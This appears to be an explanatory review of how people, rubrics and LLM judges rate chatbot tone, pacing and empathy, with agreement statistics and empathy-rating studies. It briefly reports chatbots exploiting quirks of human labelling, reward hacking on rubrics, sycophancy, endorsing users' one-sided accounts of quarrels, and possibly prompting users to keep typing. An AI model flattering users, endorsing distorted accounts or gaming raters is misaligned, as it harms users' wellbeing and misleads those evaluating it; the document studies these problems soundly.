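# Human and Rubric-Based Judgement of Tone, Pacing and Personality in Chatbots

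## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a model good at conversation, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer users the way they want. They want replies to be correct, which a machine can sometimes check, for example by running code or verifying a sum. They also care about manner, because a correct reply can still be curt, smarmy or exhausting to read. There is no set of correct answers to check manner against, so developers have relied on people who read replies and record which one they think is better, and increasingly on another language model that checks replies against written lists of criteria.

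Judgements of tone, pacing and personality can fail because raters disagree with one another about how a reply comes across, or because they agree but differ from the person who was in the conversation. Researchers have good tools for measuring disagreement among raters but much weaker ones for catching a mistake that all the raters share.

### From a judgement to a training signal

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used for its InstructGPT models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes several replies to the same prompt, and a preference rater (a person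 who compares or scores replies) judges which are better. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine replies at a time. Ranking saves effort because a ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four replies give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

The comparisons train a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The number has a definite meaning. If raters preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the model assigns that choice the probability

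$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two replies have equal rewards, a rater should be equally likely to pick either one, and if the rewards differ by 1, the rater should pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

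A choice between two replies doesn't record how strongly the rater felt. A rater who found one reply slightly stiff and a rater who found it insulting would both choose the other. Scores preserve more of this information (InstructGPT's raters also gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7), though one person's 5 may be another's 6. Rater preferences are also only one influence on how a working product behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources, and the relative weights of those signals shape the resulting behaviour.

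A rubric replaces the rater's choice with a checklist. The idea comes from educational assessment, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes three levels of detail from that field. A holistic judgement gives one verdict on the whole reply, an analytic rubric scores separate qualities, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such lists into a training signal for medical and scientific questions. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt, and an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, scored each reply against them. However the item scores are combined, the result is a single number that replaces the reward model's score. Rubrics can also list faults, so that a reply earns credit for avoiding them, as in *Reward Hacking in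 Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

With rubrics, human judgement has moved to deciding which criteria to include, or at least which model may write them. Disagreement tends to go unseen, because there is usually only one judge to apply the criteria. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), research on rubric rewards has focused almost entirely on improving the rubrics and has treated the judge, usually a single model, as a fixed detail.

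### Tone, pacing, personality and what a listener infers

Suppose a user writes that they accidentally underpaid their rent, that the landlord is annoyed and that they feel stupid. Here are three invented replies that give roughly the same advice.

- Curt: "Transfer the difference today. Add a one-line apology."
- Gentle: "Easy mistake to make, and an easy one to fix. Do you know how much you're short? Once we have the figure I'll help you write him a note."
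- Lecturing: "This happens when people don't check the amount before paying. You should transfer the difference, apologise in writing, set up a standing order for the correct sum and keep a record of every payment from now on, since a landlord is entitled to expect the full rent on time."

Tone is the attitude a reply conveys through its wording or, in speech, through the voice. The curt reply is businesslike or brusque, the gentle one is friendly, and the lecture is reproachful. Pacing in text is how much a reply includes in one turn and how the conversation unfolds from there. In the gentle reply, the chatbot asks a question and leaves the note for later, while in the lecture it says everything at once. In speech, pacing is the timing of words, pauses and turns. Perceived personality is the set of stable traits that people attribute to a chatbot from how it communicates, whether or not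 its designers intended them. After a week of lectures, for example, a user might well conclude that the chatbot is pedantic. A rater who sees a single reply can judge its tone directly but has to extrapolate to judge personality.

People could reasonably disagree with any of these readings. For example, some would find the curt reply cold, while others would find it considerate because it spares an embarrassed person any fuss.

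Psychologists have two widely used models of what people infer from cues like these. One is the stereotype content model, proposed by Susan Fiske and her colleagues, in which people judge a new group or person on warmth and competence. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* describes warmth as the perceived intent to help or harm, and competence as the ability to carry out that intent. *The neural representation of stereotype content* adds that people infer warmth from assumed intentions, and competence from assumed status, power and resources. The model was developed for social groups, but researchers have also applied it to machines. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* uses warmth and competence to study a conversational agent.

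The interpersonal circumplex describes how one person behaves towards another. It is a circle with two perpendicular axes, dominance to submission and warmth to coldness, which give the four quadrants that *Distant and Distressed* lists: warm-dominant, cold-dominant, cold-submissive and warm-submissive. The lecture belongs somewhere in the cold-dominant quadrant. A chatbot that apologises constantly and agrees with whatever the user said last would be warm-submissive. The axes also relate to the more familiar traits used in personality tests. *PsychAdapter* treats warmth and dominance as extraversion and agreeableness rotated by 22.5 degrees, and uses the conversion to make a language model write from different points on the circle.

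These models supply the terms warmth, status and intent. Warmth is how friendly a speaker seems. Status, in the circumplex sense, is how high or low the speaker seems to place itself relative to the listener. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* counts showing others one's status and power among dominant, or "agentic", acts. In Fiske's model, status is a person's standing in the world, which contributes to how competent they seem. The difference matters because a chatbot can seem extremely able without talking down to anyone. Intent is what the speaker seems to want. Fiske's model includes intent in warmth, but it can be useful to separate them for chatbots, because a friendly chatbot may seem to want to help, to flatter, or to keep the user typing.

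The circumplex tradition also holds that dominance tends to draw out submission and warmth tends to draw out warmth, a principle that *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* calls complementarity. If this carries over to chatbots, a user being lectured by one feels pressure to submit that a rater reading the transcript afterwards does not.

### Putting a number on agreement

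The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Percent agreement is hard to compare across studies because it depends on how often raters would agree by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that a rater who picks at random between two replies agrees with anyone else half the time. With four replies, they would agree a quarter of the time.

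Raters agree by chance more often when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 chatbot replies as warm or not warm. Most chatbots are polite, so each rater labels 90 of the replies warm.

| | Rater B: warm | Rater B: not warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: warm | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: not warm | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 replies, which sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

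$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each rater kept their own mix of labels but handed them out at random. Here $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 0.11.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low here because, of the ten replies in the table that Rater A labelled not warm, Rater B agreed on only two, and random labelling would have produced one such agreement. The sample contained so few cold replies that the raters had little opportunity to show they can tell cold from warm, so the low kappa is weak evidence against them. A sample with more cold replies might have yielded a much higher kappa. For comparison, 72% agreement on a choice between two equally likely replies gives a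 kappa of $(0.72-0.50)/0.50 = 0.44$. On ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of them, with gaps where somebody skipped an item, and with categories, ranks or numbers, provided that one picks a suitable measure of how far apart two judgements are:

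$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between judgements drawn at random from the whole pool. For the table above, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa.

When raters give scores, say on a slider from 1 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in the scores into three parts: real differences between replies ($\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}$), differences in how generous the raters are ($\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$), and everything left over ($\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$). The reliability of one rater is the share that belongs to the replies, and averaging over $k$ raters shrinks the other two parts by a factor of $k$:

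$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/k}.$$

Write $r$ for the single-rater value and a little algebra turns the right-hand formula into the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

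Take $r = 0.24$, which is about what Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found for single raters of written replies. Three raters bring the average to 0.49 and nine bring it to 0.74. For a reliability of 0.80, a common target, solve for $k$:

$$k = \frac{0.80 \times (1 - 0.24)}{0.24 \times (1 - 0.80)} = \frac{0.608}{0.048} \approx 12.7,$$

so 13 raters. The same effect shows up in plain choices: in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one rater matched the researchers' own choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time.

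A paper that reports 0.80 for the average of 13 raters and a paper that reports 0.24 for a single rater may therefore have identical data. The higher figure means that another panel of 13 would produce similar averages, not that any two members of the panel agree. Like kappa, the ICC also depends on the sample. If all the replies are polished and much alike, $\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}$ shrinks and reliability falls, even though the raters are judging in the same way.

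### What low agreement can mean

The ICC does not separate differences in taste from rater error. If one rater likes chatty replies and another can't stand them, their disagreement is counted in $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$, together with lapses of attention and misread instructions. A low ICC could therefore result from careless raters, a vague question, or real differences in what people want. Careless raters can be screened out and a vague question can be rewritten, but if people want different things, their answers should not be averaged.

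People usually first blame carelessness when raters disagree, which can be tested by showing a rater the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, did this with existing data from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair scored by one person, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a stock greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

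Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater was inconsistent because nobody has a settled opinion about a stock greeting, yet the form requires a number. Of the 44 inconsistent cases where prompt and reply were exactly identical, they attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, and only 4 to mishaps such as not reading the reply. In an example of a made-up preference, the same person found a neutral answer about a celebrity balanced one day and evasive another. These are small numbers, and the researchers inferred the causes from the content without asking the raters. Still, they note that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so screening alone would not remove it. Similarly, in the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not make the reward model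 more accurate.

Repeating items does not reveal whether a question is vague. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent from week to week while judging something different from the other two. "Warm" and "natural" are surely no less ambiguous. To detect these differences, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or test whether an item functions differently across groups of people.

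Raters' tastes also differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of replies. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disagreements and assigned reasons, often several to one case.

| Reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
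|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers chatbot mistakes that some raters missed or minded less than others, not careless rating. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual leanings rather than noise. That seems broadly right, but their own labels for the reasons matched one another only moderately (kappa of about 0.6). Disputes over length may also come from a vague question. Raters asked "which reply is better" are not told for whom, so one who imagines a hurried reader will choose differently from one who imagines a student.

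When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models in the standard ways, the models favoured one reply about as strongly where raters had disagreed as where they had agreed.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

A score is valid if it measures the quality that researchers want it to measure. This is impossible when raters cannot agree at all, but high agreement does not guarantee validity. If researchers tell raters to count a reply as warm whenever it contains an exclamation mark, kappa will be nearly 1, but the score will measure punctuation instead of warmth.

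Two raters can learn to agree with each other and still interpret a guideline differently from other raters. In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), twelve researchers worked in six pairs, rating chatbot replies on five-point scales for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All the pairs started from the same one-line definitions. Two pairs rated a batch of 50 replies, discussed their differences and rated it again until each pair's average kappa reached 0.7, within the 0.6 to 0.8 range that language researchers commonly accept as sufficient. Agreement across pairs was lower, on humanlikeness because the pairs had adopted different rules, as their notes show. One pair ignored whether a reply was appropriate, while the other took grammatical errors into account. The remaining pairs split over whether to consider the prompt, so a reply that parroted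 the user could count as very humanlike under one rule and not at all humanlike under another.

Lee and colleagues gave the guidelines to crowdworkers hired online. On humanlikeness, workers who shared a guideline agreed with kappas of 0.19 and 0.30, where the two original pairs of raters had reached 0.7. Workers with different guidelines agreed at 0.09. Agreement on appropriateness was higher, at 0.37 and 0.58 within guidelines and 0.37 between them, presumably because people already share a notion of it. The raters in the original pairs had all co-written the paper, so the exact figures may not apply to professional annotators. The underlying problem probably does, because any team that settles edge cases by discussion will settle some of them arbitrarily. Lee and colleagues also cite an evaluation of text summaries in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts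 agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

Averaging more raters does not reduce an error they all share. The Spearman-Brown formula describes how individual quirks cancel out, but if all 13 raters favour long replies, their average will too. Testing the trained chatbot on the people who supplied the training data does not help either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned that good marks from the same raters show only that training fitted their judgements, and that models have an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

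The obvious outside standard for judging tone is the person the chatbot was talking to, but preference raters are usually somebody else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user intended. Such mistakes matter at least as much for manner as for content, because whether the curt reply about the rent was kind depends on the user's mood, which the rater has to guess. But users are not a perfect standard either. In PRISM, users score their own conversations, so each of the scores for that greeting (10, 50 and 100) came from a user rating a reply to their own hello.

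## Experiments on judging warmth and empathy in written conversation

Comforting messages are a good test of how well people judge manner, because the recipient usually wants to feel understood at least as much as to learn anything. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how communication experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges rated such messages. The raters were asked only about empathic communication, meaning words that may make a person feel understood, and not about whether the supporter felt any empathy. The same questions can therefore be used to rate chatbots, but every supporter in these conversations was human, so the results apply to chatbot replies only by analogy.

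In each conversation, one party describes a personal difficulty and the other, the supporter, tries to help. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections. Each collection has its own framework, a set of questions about the supporter's replies.

| Framework | Type of conversation | Questions | Scale | Crowdworkers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short exchange between paid strangers about an emotional event | 3 | 5 points | 2 |
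| EPITOME | Reddit post about mental health, with one reply | 3 | 3 points | 1, after up to an hour's training |
| Perceived Empathy | Recorded account of a personal situation, with one written reply | 9 | 7 points | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chat about trouble at work | 6 | 5 points | 2 to 11 |

Each expert answered these 21 questions for each of 50 conversations, giving 1,050 ratings. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They answered the same questions as the crowdworkers and also had a brief overview. The LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. Each received written guidance on empathic communication and three example conversations that experts had scored. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main results use only Gemini's.

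### How closely the groups agreed

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. For crowdworkers and experts, the 2025 preprint gives a median of 0.33 in the results but 0.20 in the discussion. The safer figure is 0.33 because it matches the median of the 21 values in the preprint's table. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

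It is tempting to read 0.60 against 0.58 as a draw, but the numbers come from different comparisons. The 0.58 comes from comparing one expert with another. For the 0.60, Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any single rater. Suppose a fourth expert, as good as the others, had joined the study. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, this expert should agree with the average of the other three at about

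$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.58)/3}} \approx 0.68.$$

So Gemini probably did slightly worse than an expert. The crowdworkers reached only 0.33, even though they had the same advantage and their ratings were also averages in most of the collections.

Gemini also tended to agree less with the experts on questions where the experts agreed less with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two levels of agreement was 0.67. The same correlation for the crowd was only 0.17.

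Many studies of LLM judges skip these comparisons, treat the experts' median as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of its finds that are true. Kumar and colleagues show that, for ratings of manner, this score depends heavily on how the scale is divided. When they compared the crowd with one expert on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16.4 out of 100 if the two had to give exactly the same rating on the seven-point scale. When they split the same ratings into "low" and "high", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they made the split.

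### Visible acts and inner states

Agreement varied widely between questions. The table gives the weighted kappas for a selection of them, ordered by expert agreement.

| What the question asks about | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the seeker's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
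| Shifting the focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort put into the reply (Perceived Empathy) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel validated (Perceived Empathy) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Expressing warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
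| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by what raters can see in the transcript. Questions and advice are easy to identify, but to judge whether the supporter communicated understanding, a rater must guess what the supporter meant and how the listener took it.

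This explains the top of the table well, but some items further down don't fit. The experts' agreement on how much effort somebody put into a reply was 0.66, even though effort can't be observed directly. Their agreement on paraphrasing, which is visible in the text, was only 0.43. Presumably everyone judged effort by the same outward sign, most likely length. The paraphrasing question asks how far the supporter paraphrased in order to demonstrate understanding, so one expert may have counted paraphrases while another considered whether they showed much understanding. Experts seem to agree when they share a cue, even if the cue is not what they were supposed to judge.

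Fluency looks like a different kind of exception. Almost anyone can tell whether a sentence is garbled, but if nearly all the replies were fluent, kappa would be low because the experts had little variation to agree about. The same happens when 90 of 100 chatbot replies are warm.

The low figure for communicating understanding may be partly because one expert interpreted the question differently from the other two. One pair of experts agreed at 0.62, while the other two pairs agreed at 0.26 and 0.29. A difference in interpretation would also explain how Gemini could agree with the experts at 0.59 when they agreed so poorly with each other, since the median of three ratings tends to follow the two that are close.

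Training might fix this sort of problem. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students learned a coding scheme before they rated therapy sessions. Agreement between their ratings and a language model's was highest on interpretation (an intraclass correlation of 0.749) and exploration (0.732), and lower on emotional reactions (0.601). The check covered only 50 utterances per quality, and the students were not clinicians. Still, it suggests that "interpretation" can work as a category, and that Kumar's experts lacked a shared rule for it. Kumar and colleagues call their expert agreement a conservative lower bound, because communication researchers normally train together on a detailed scheme until they agree well enough.

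*Reading between the lines* (2026), a study of how accurately people and language models infer emotions, concludes that the meaning of the words alone can be enough for an accurate judgement, though people may not make full use of it. If so, some disagreement about how a person felt comes from readers missing evidence in the text.

Intent is harder to judge, particularly for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot ends each message by offering to keep talking. All raters can see the offer, but some will think it is meant to help and others that it is meant to keep the user typing, and nothing else in the text will show who is right. If the raters do agree, they may simply share an assumption about what such offers mean, as they may have shared one about length and effort. A developer who wants reliable ratings would do better to ask raters whether the chatbot made the offer, and to find out separately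 how users interpret it. The drawback is that users may well object to the apparent motive, which raters would no longer be judging.

### Questions that measure the same thing

The nine Perceived Empathy questions cover, among other things, how far a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Psychologists can distinguish these feelings in theory, but the experts' ratings of them mostly rose and fell together.

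Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For each question, they checked how well the scores on the framework's other questions predict its scores. If the others account for a share $R^2$ of the variation, then

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}.$$

A question unrelated to the others has a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1. At a VIF of 10, the other questions account for 90% of its variation, so it adds little information. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions exceeded 10, as did all three in Empathetic Dialogues. The high VIF for fluency is odd, since a fluent reply can be cold. Perhaps the experts formed a general impression of each reply and let it influence every score, known as a halo effect.

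Because the eight questions overlap, the experts may have agreed on a single broad judgement, "this reply is supportive", and recorded it eight times. The headline median of 0.58 has the same weakness, since nine of the 21 questions come from this framework. A rubric that added up such items would count the general impression repeatedly while appearing detailed.

Judges can also be asked about qualities that are easier to separate. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to posts by Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Two LLM judges scored each reply on nine behaviours, and the scores fell into three groups, named Soothe (comforting the person), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). If a user writes that their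 sister skipped their birthday out of jealousy, "That must have hurt" soothes, "she may have had another reason" reframes, and "she's obviously jealous of you" endorses.

Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe (a correlation of 0.04) and to Reframe (−0.10), while Soothe and Reframe were modestly related (0.31). A comforting reply was about as likely to endorse the user's story as an uncomforting one. Questions about feeling understood, validated or cared for measure comfort, so they would tend not to show whether a reply endorses the user's story. These correlations come from LLM judges, though, and human raters given the same nine questions might show more of a halo effect.

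### Where crowdworkers went wrong

Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the study's 21 questions, a pattern they call empathy inflation. They suggest that untrained raters give a supporter credit for seeming to mean well, whatever the message does. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they acknowledge that the crowdworkers may just have put in less effort.

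In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter replies to the other person's troubles with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissing emotions because it treats one person's bad experience as something that happens to everybody. Four crowdworkers each marked the line differently: as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. Over the whole conversation, the experts and the LLMs found no instance of the supporter encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding, while the crowd's averages on these were 2 and 3 out of 5, respectively.

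The experts seem to have described the words correctly, but the line might not have hurt. It could be companionable if a friend said it with a sigh. Asking the recipient would be the natural way to settle this, but in the Lend an Ear conversations a language model played the person with a problem. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a 2026 working paper by the same group, describes this set-up in more detail.

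Misreadings like this were common. Among the conversations that the median expert marked as dismissive, 48% had at least one crowdworker who saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts split in that way. The 48% overstates how often an individual worker made the mistake, because a conversation typically had three workers and one misreading was enough to count it. If each worker had a one-in-five chance of misreading a conversation this way, that share would be $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$. An error rate of about a fifth is still high for a distinction as basic as whether someone's feelings were dismissed or acknowledged. Gemini did not do much better. Its agreement with the experts on dismissal was 0.17, and in a supplementary comparison of two prompting methods, no model scored above 0.14.

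Chi and colleagues also found that lay raters often missed it when actual chatbot replies endorsed the user's version of events. When two clinically trained raters had independently identified endorsement, the majority of lay raters caught it in only 60% of cases, though these should have been the clearer ones. Lay raters rarely saw endorsement that wasn't there (their specificity was 86%). GPT-5.6 soothed users more than it did by default when told to respond as either a close friend or a therapist, but it endorsed their version of events more as a friend and less as a therapist. Lay raters found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful and desirable.

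In Northwestern University's account of the study, Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, compares empathic communication to a muscle and says that people who haven't learned its patterns can't truly recognise them in a conversation. But not everyone in the study had the same chance to learn them. The models' instructions included several pages of annotated examples, one of which explains that asking people whether they have anyone else to talk to can push them away. In an EPITOME conversation that Kumar and colleagues discuss, the supporter asks this kind of question. A crowdworker rated it as a strong attempt to explore the seeker's feelings, but the experts rated it as weak because it passed the job of support to others. The models' instructions already contained the experts' objection, and nothing suggests that the worker had seen it.

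Kumar and colleagues argue that training would not close the gap between crowd workers and experts. The EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training, yet on simple questions about exploring feelings they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. But on whether a reply expresses warmth or concern, a single trained worker agreed with the median expert at a kappa of 0.70, which was the crowd's best result on any question and higher than the experts' own 0.53. The EPITOME workers' three kappas (0.70, 0.51 and 0.37) were also all above the crowd's overall median of 0.33. EPITOME's three-point scale may have helped, so these results don't prove that training works, but an hour of training looks more promising than Kumar and colleagues suggest.

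### Agreement with the person who wanted comfort

So far the experts have served as the standard, but in one collection the people who had described their difficulties also rated the replies they got, which provides a second standard. Their ratings cover six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions: understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. On these six, the median weighted kappa with the support seekers' ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and only 0.11 for the experts.

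This result counts against the idea that experts are the better judges. Raters judged how far a reply would make the discloser feel understood, seen and so on, and the discloser is surely the best authority on that. The experts agreed with one another on the six questions at between 0.55 and 0.65, but hardly at all with the discloser. The crowd's 0.33 is also low. Because the six questions overlap heavily, the result is closer to one finding than to six.

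Kumar and colleagues reply that the crowd's advantage may not be real. Support seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness towards a stranger who had tried to help. Crowdworkers also scored generously, and when two groups both give high scores, their ratings will look similar even if neither group is very good at telling good replies from bad ones.

The arithmetic of weighted kappa shows how far this argument can go. With the usual squared weights, kappa depends on the two raters' means ($\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$), their variances ($s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$) and their covariance ($s_{xy}$):

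$$\kappa_w = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The last term in the denominator penalises any difference in how generous the raters are. Take three replies with these invented scores.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Crowd | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Support seekers | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In a hypothetical case where all three groups rank the replies in the same order and put the same distance between them, kappa between the experts and the seekers is only 0.13, because their averages are three points apart. Between the crowd and the seekers, it is 0.57. So generosity alone can make the crowd look much closer to the seekers than the experts are, even when every group is equally good at telling the replies apart. A measure that ignores the average level, such as a rank correlation, would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only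 kappas for this comparison.

The same reasoning weakens the case against the crowd. In the invented scores, kappa between the crowd and the experts is only 0.25, even though their rankings are identical. Some of the crowd's poor agreement with the experts must come from leniency rather than misreading, since workers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 questions. Leniency can't explain all of it, because calling a dismissive message validating is a different mistake from giving it a 4 instead of a 3.

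Calling the seekers' higher ratings "inflation" also assumes that the experts' ratings are correct. A seeker who gives a reply 6 out of 7 for making them feel cared for may have done so out of politeness, or may have felt cared for. A few clumsy but kind sentences from a stranger can mean a good deal to somebody who is upset, and an expert who compares them with a textbook response may be too strict.

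A developer could still side with the experts because good support should do more than make people feel understood. Chi and colleagues point to research on co-rumination, in which friends who keep going over a problem together give each other warmth and support but make the distress worse. A user might sincerely rate an endorsing reply as the most caring one and be no better off, or be pushed further into a quarrel. The clinically trained rater would then be right about the reply's effect, even though the user had accurately reported how it felt. Chi and colleagues didn't test this. The people who wrote the Reddit posts never saw the replies, and nobody measured how anyone felt afterwards.

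The choice of rater therefore depends on the question. Experts are the better choice for judging whether a supporter asked questions, gave unwanted advice or endorsed one side of a quarrel. There is little reason to ask an expert whether a reply made someone feel cared for if that person is available to ask. Preference raters usually answer a vaguer question, such as which reply is better, that mixes both kinds of judgement.

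### Which message is warmer, and by how much

Leniency matters less when raters compare two messages instead of scoring each one, since a generous rater will be generous to both. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) collected such comparisons for warmth and competence, the two dimensions of Fiske's stereotype content model. They used them to check material for a study of how language models represent users, so the messages imitate what people write to a chatbot, not what it replies.

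Language models wrote the messages following instructions, for example to write in the voice of a user who is "friendly and unintelligent" or "unapproachable and unintelligent". Each pair was meant to test either warmth or competence, and the intended level of the other quality stayed the same. Four language technology researchers all rated the same 60 pairs, half for warmth and half for competence, on a four-point scale from 1 (the first message is much warmer, or much more competent) to 4 (the second one is).

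The raters largely agreed on which message was warmer or more competent, with kappas from 0.65 to 0.97 across the six possible pairs of raters. On the full four-point ratings, the kappas fell to between 0.24 and 0.65, apparently because the raters found it much harder to agree on the size of the difference.

The size of that drop depends on the measure, though. If one rater answers 1 and another answers 2, both have chosen the first message, but an unweighted kappa counts this as complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for ratings that are close, and Deas and McKeown report an alpha of 0.78 for the plain choices and 0.71 for the full ratings, which is a small drop. The raters probably saw much the same differences between the messages, but some said "much warmer" more readily than others.

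The raters' choices also agreed with the traits that the models had been told to express, with a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. A rater can often recognise coldness from a few words, such as "what's the point of even talking to you" in one of the cold messages. Judging competence takes more inference, because a user who asks for help with a laptop may know little about computers but be capable in other areas.

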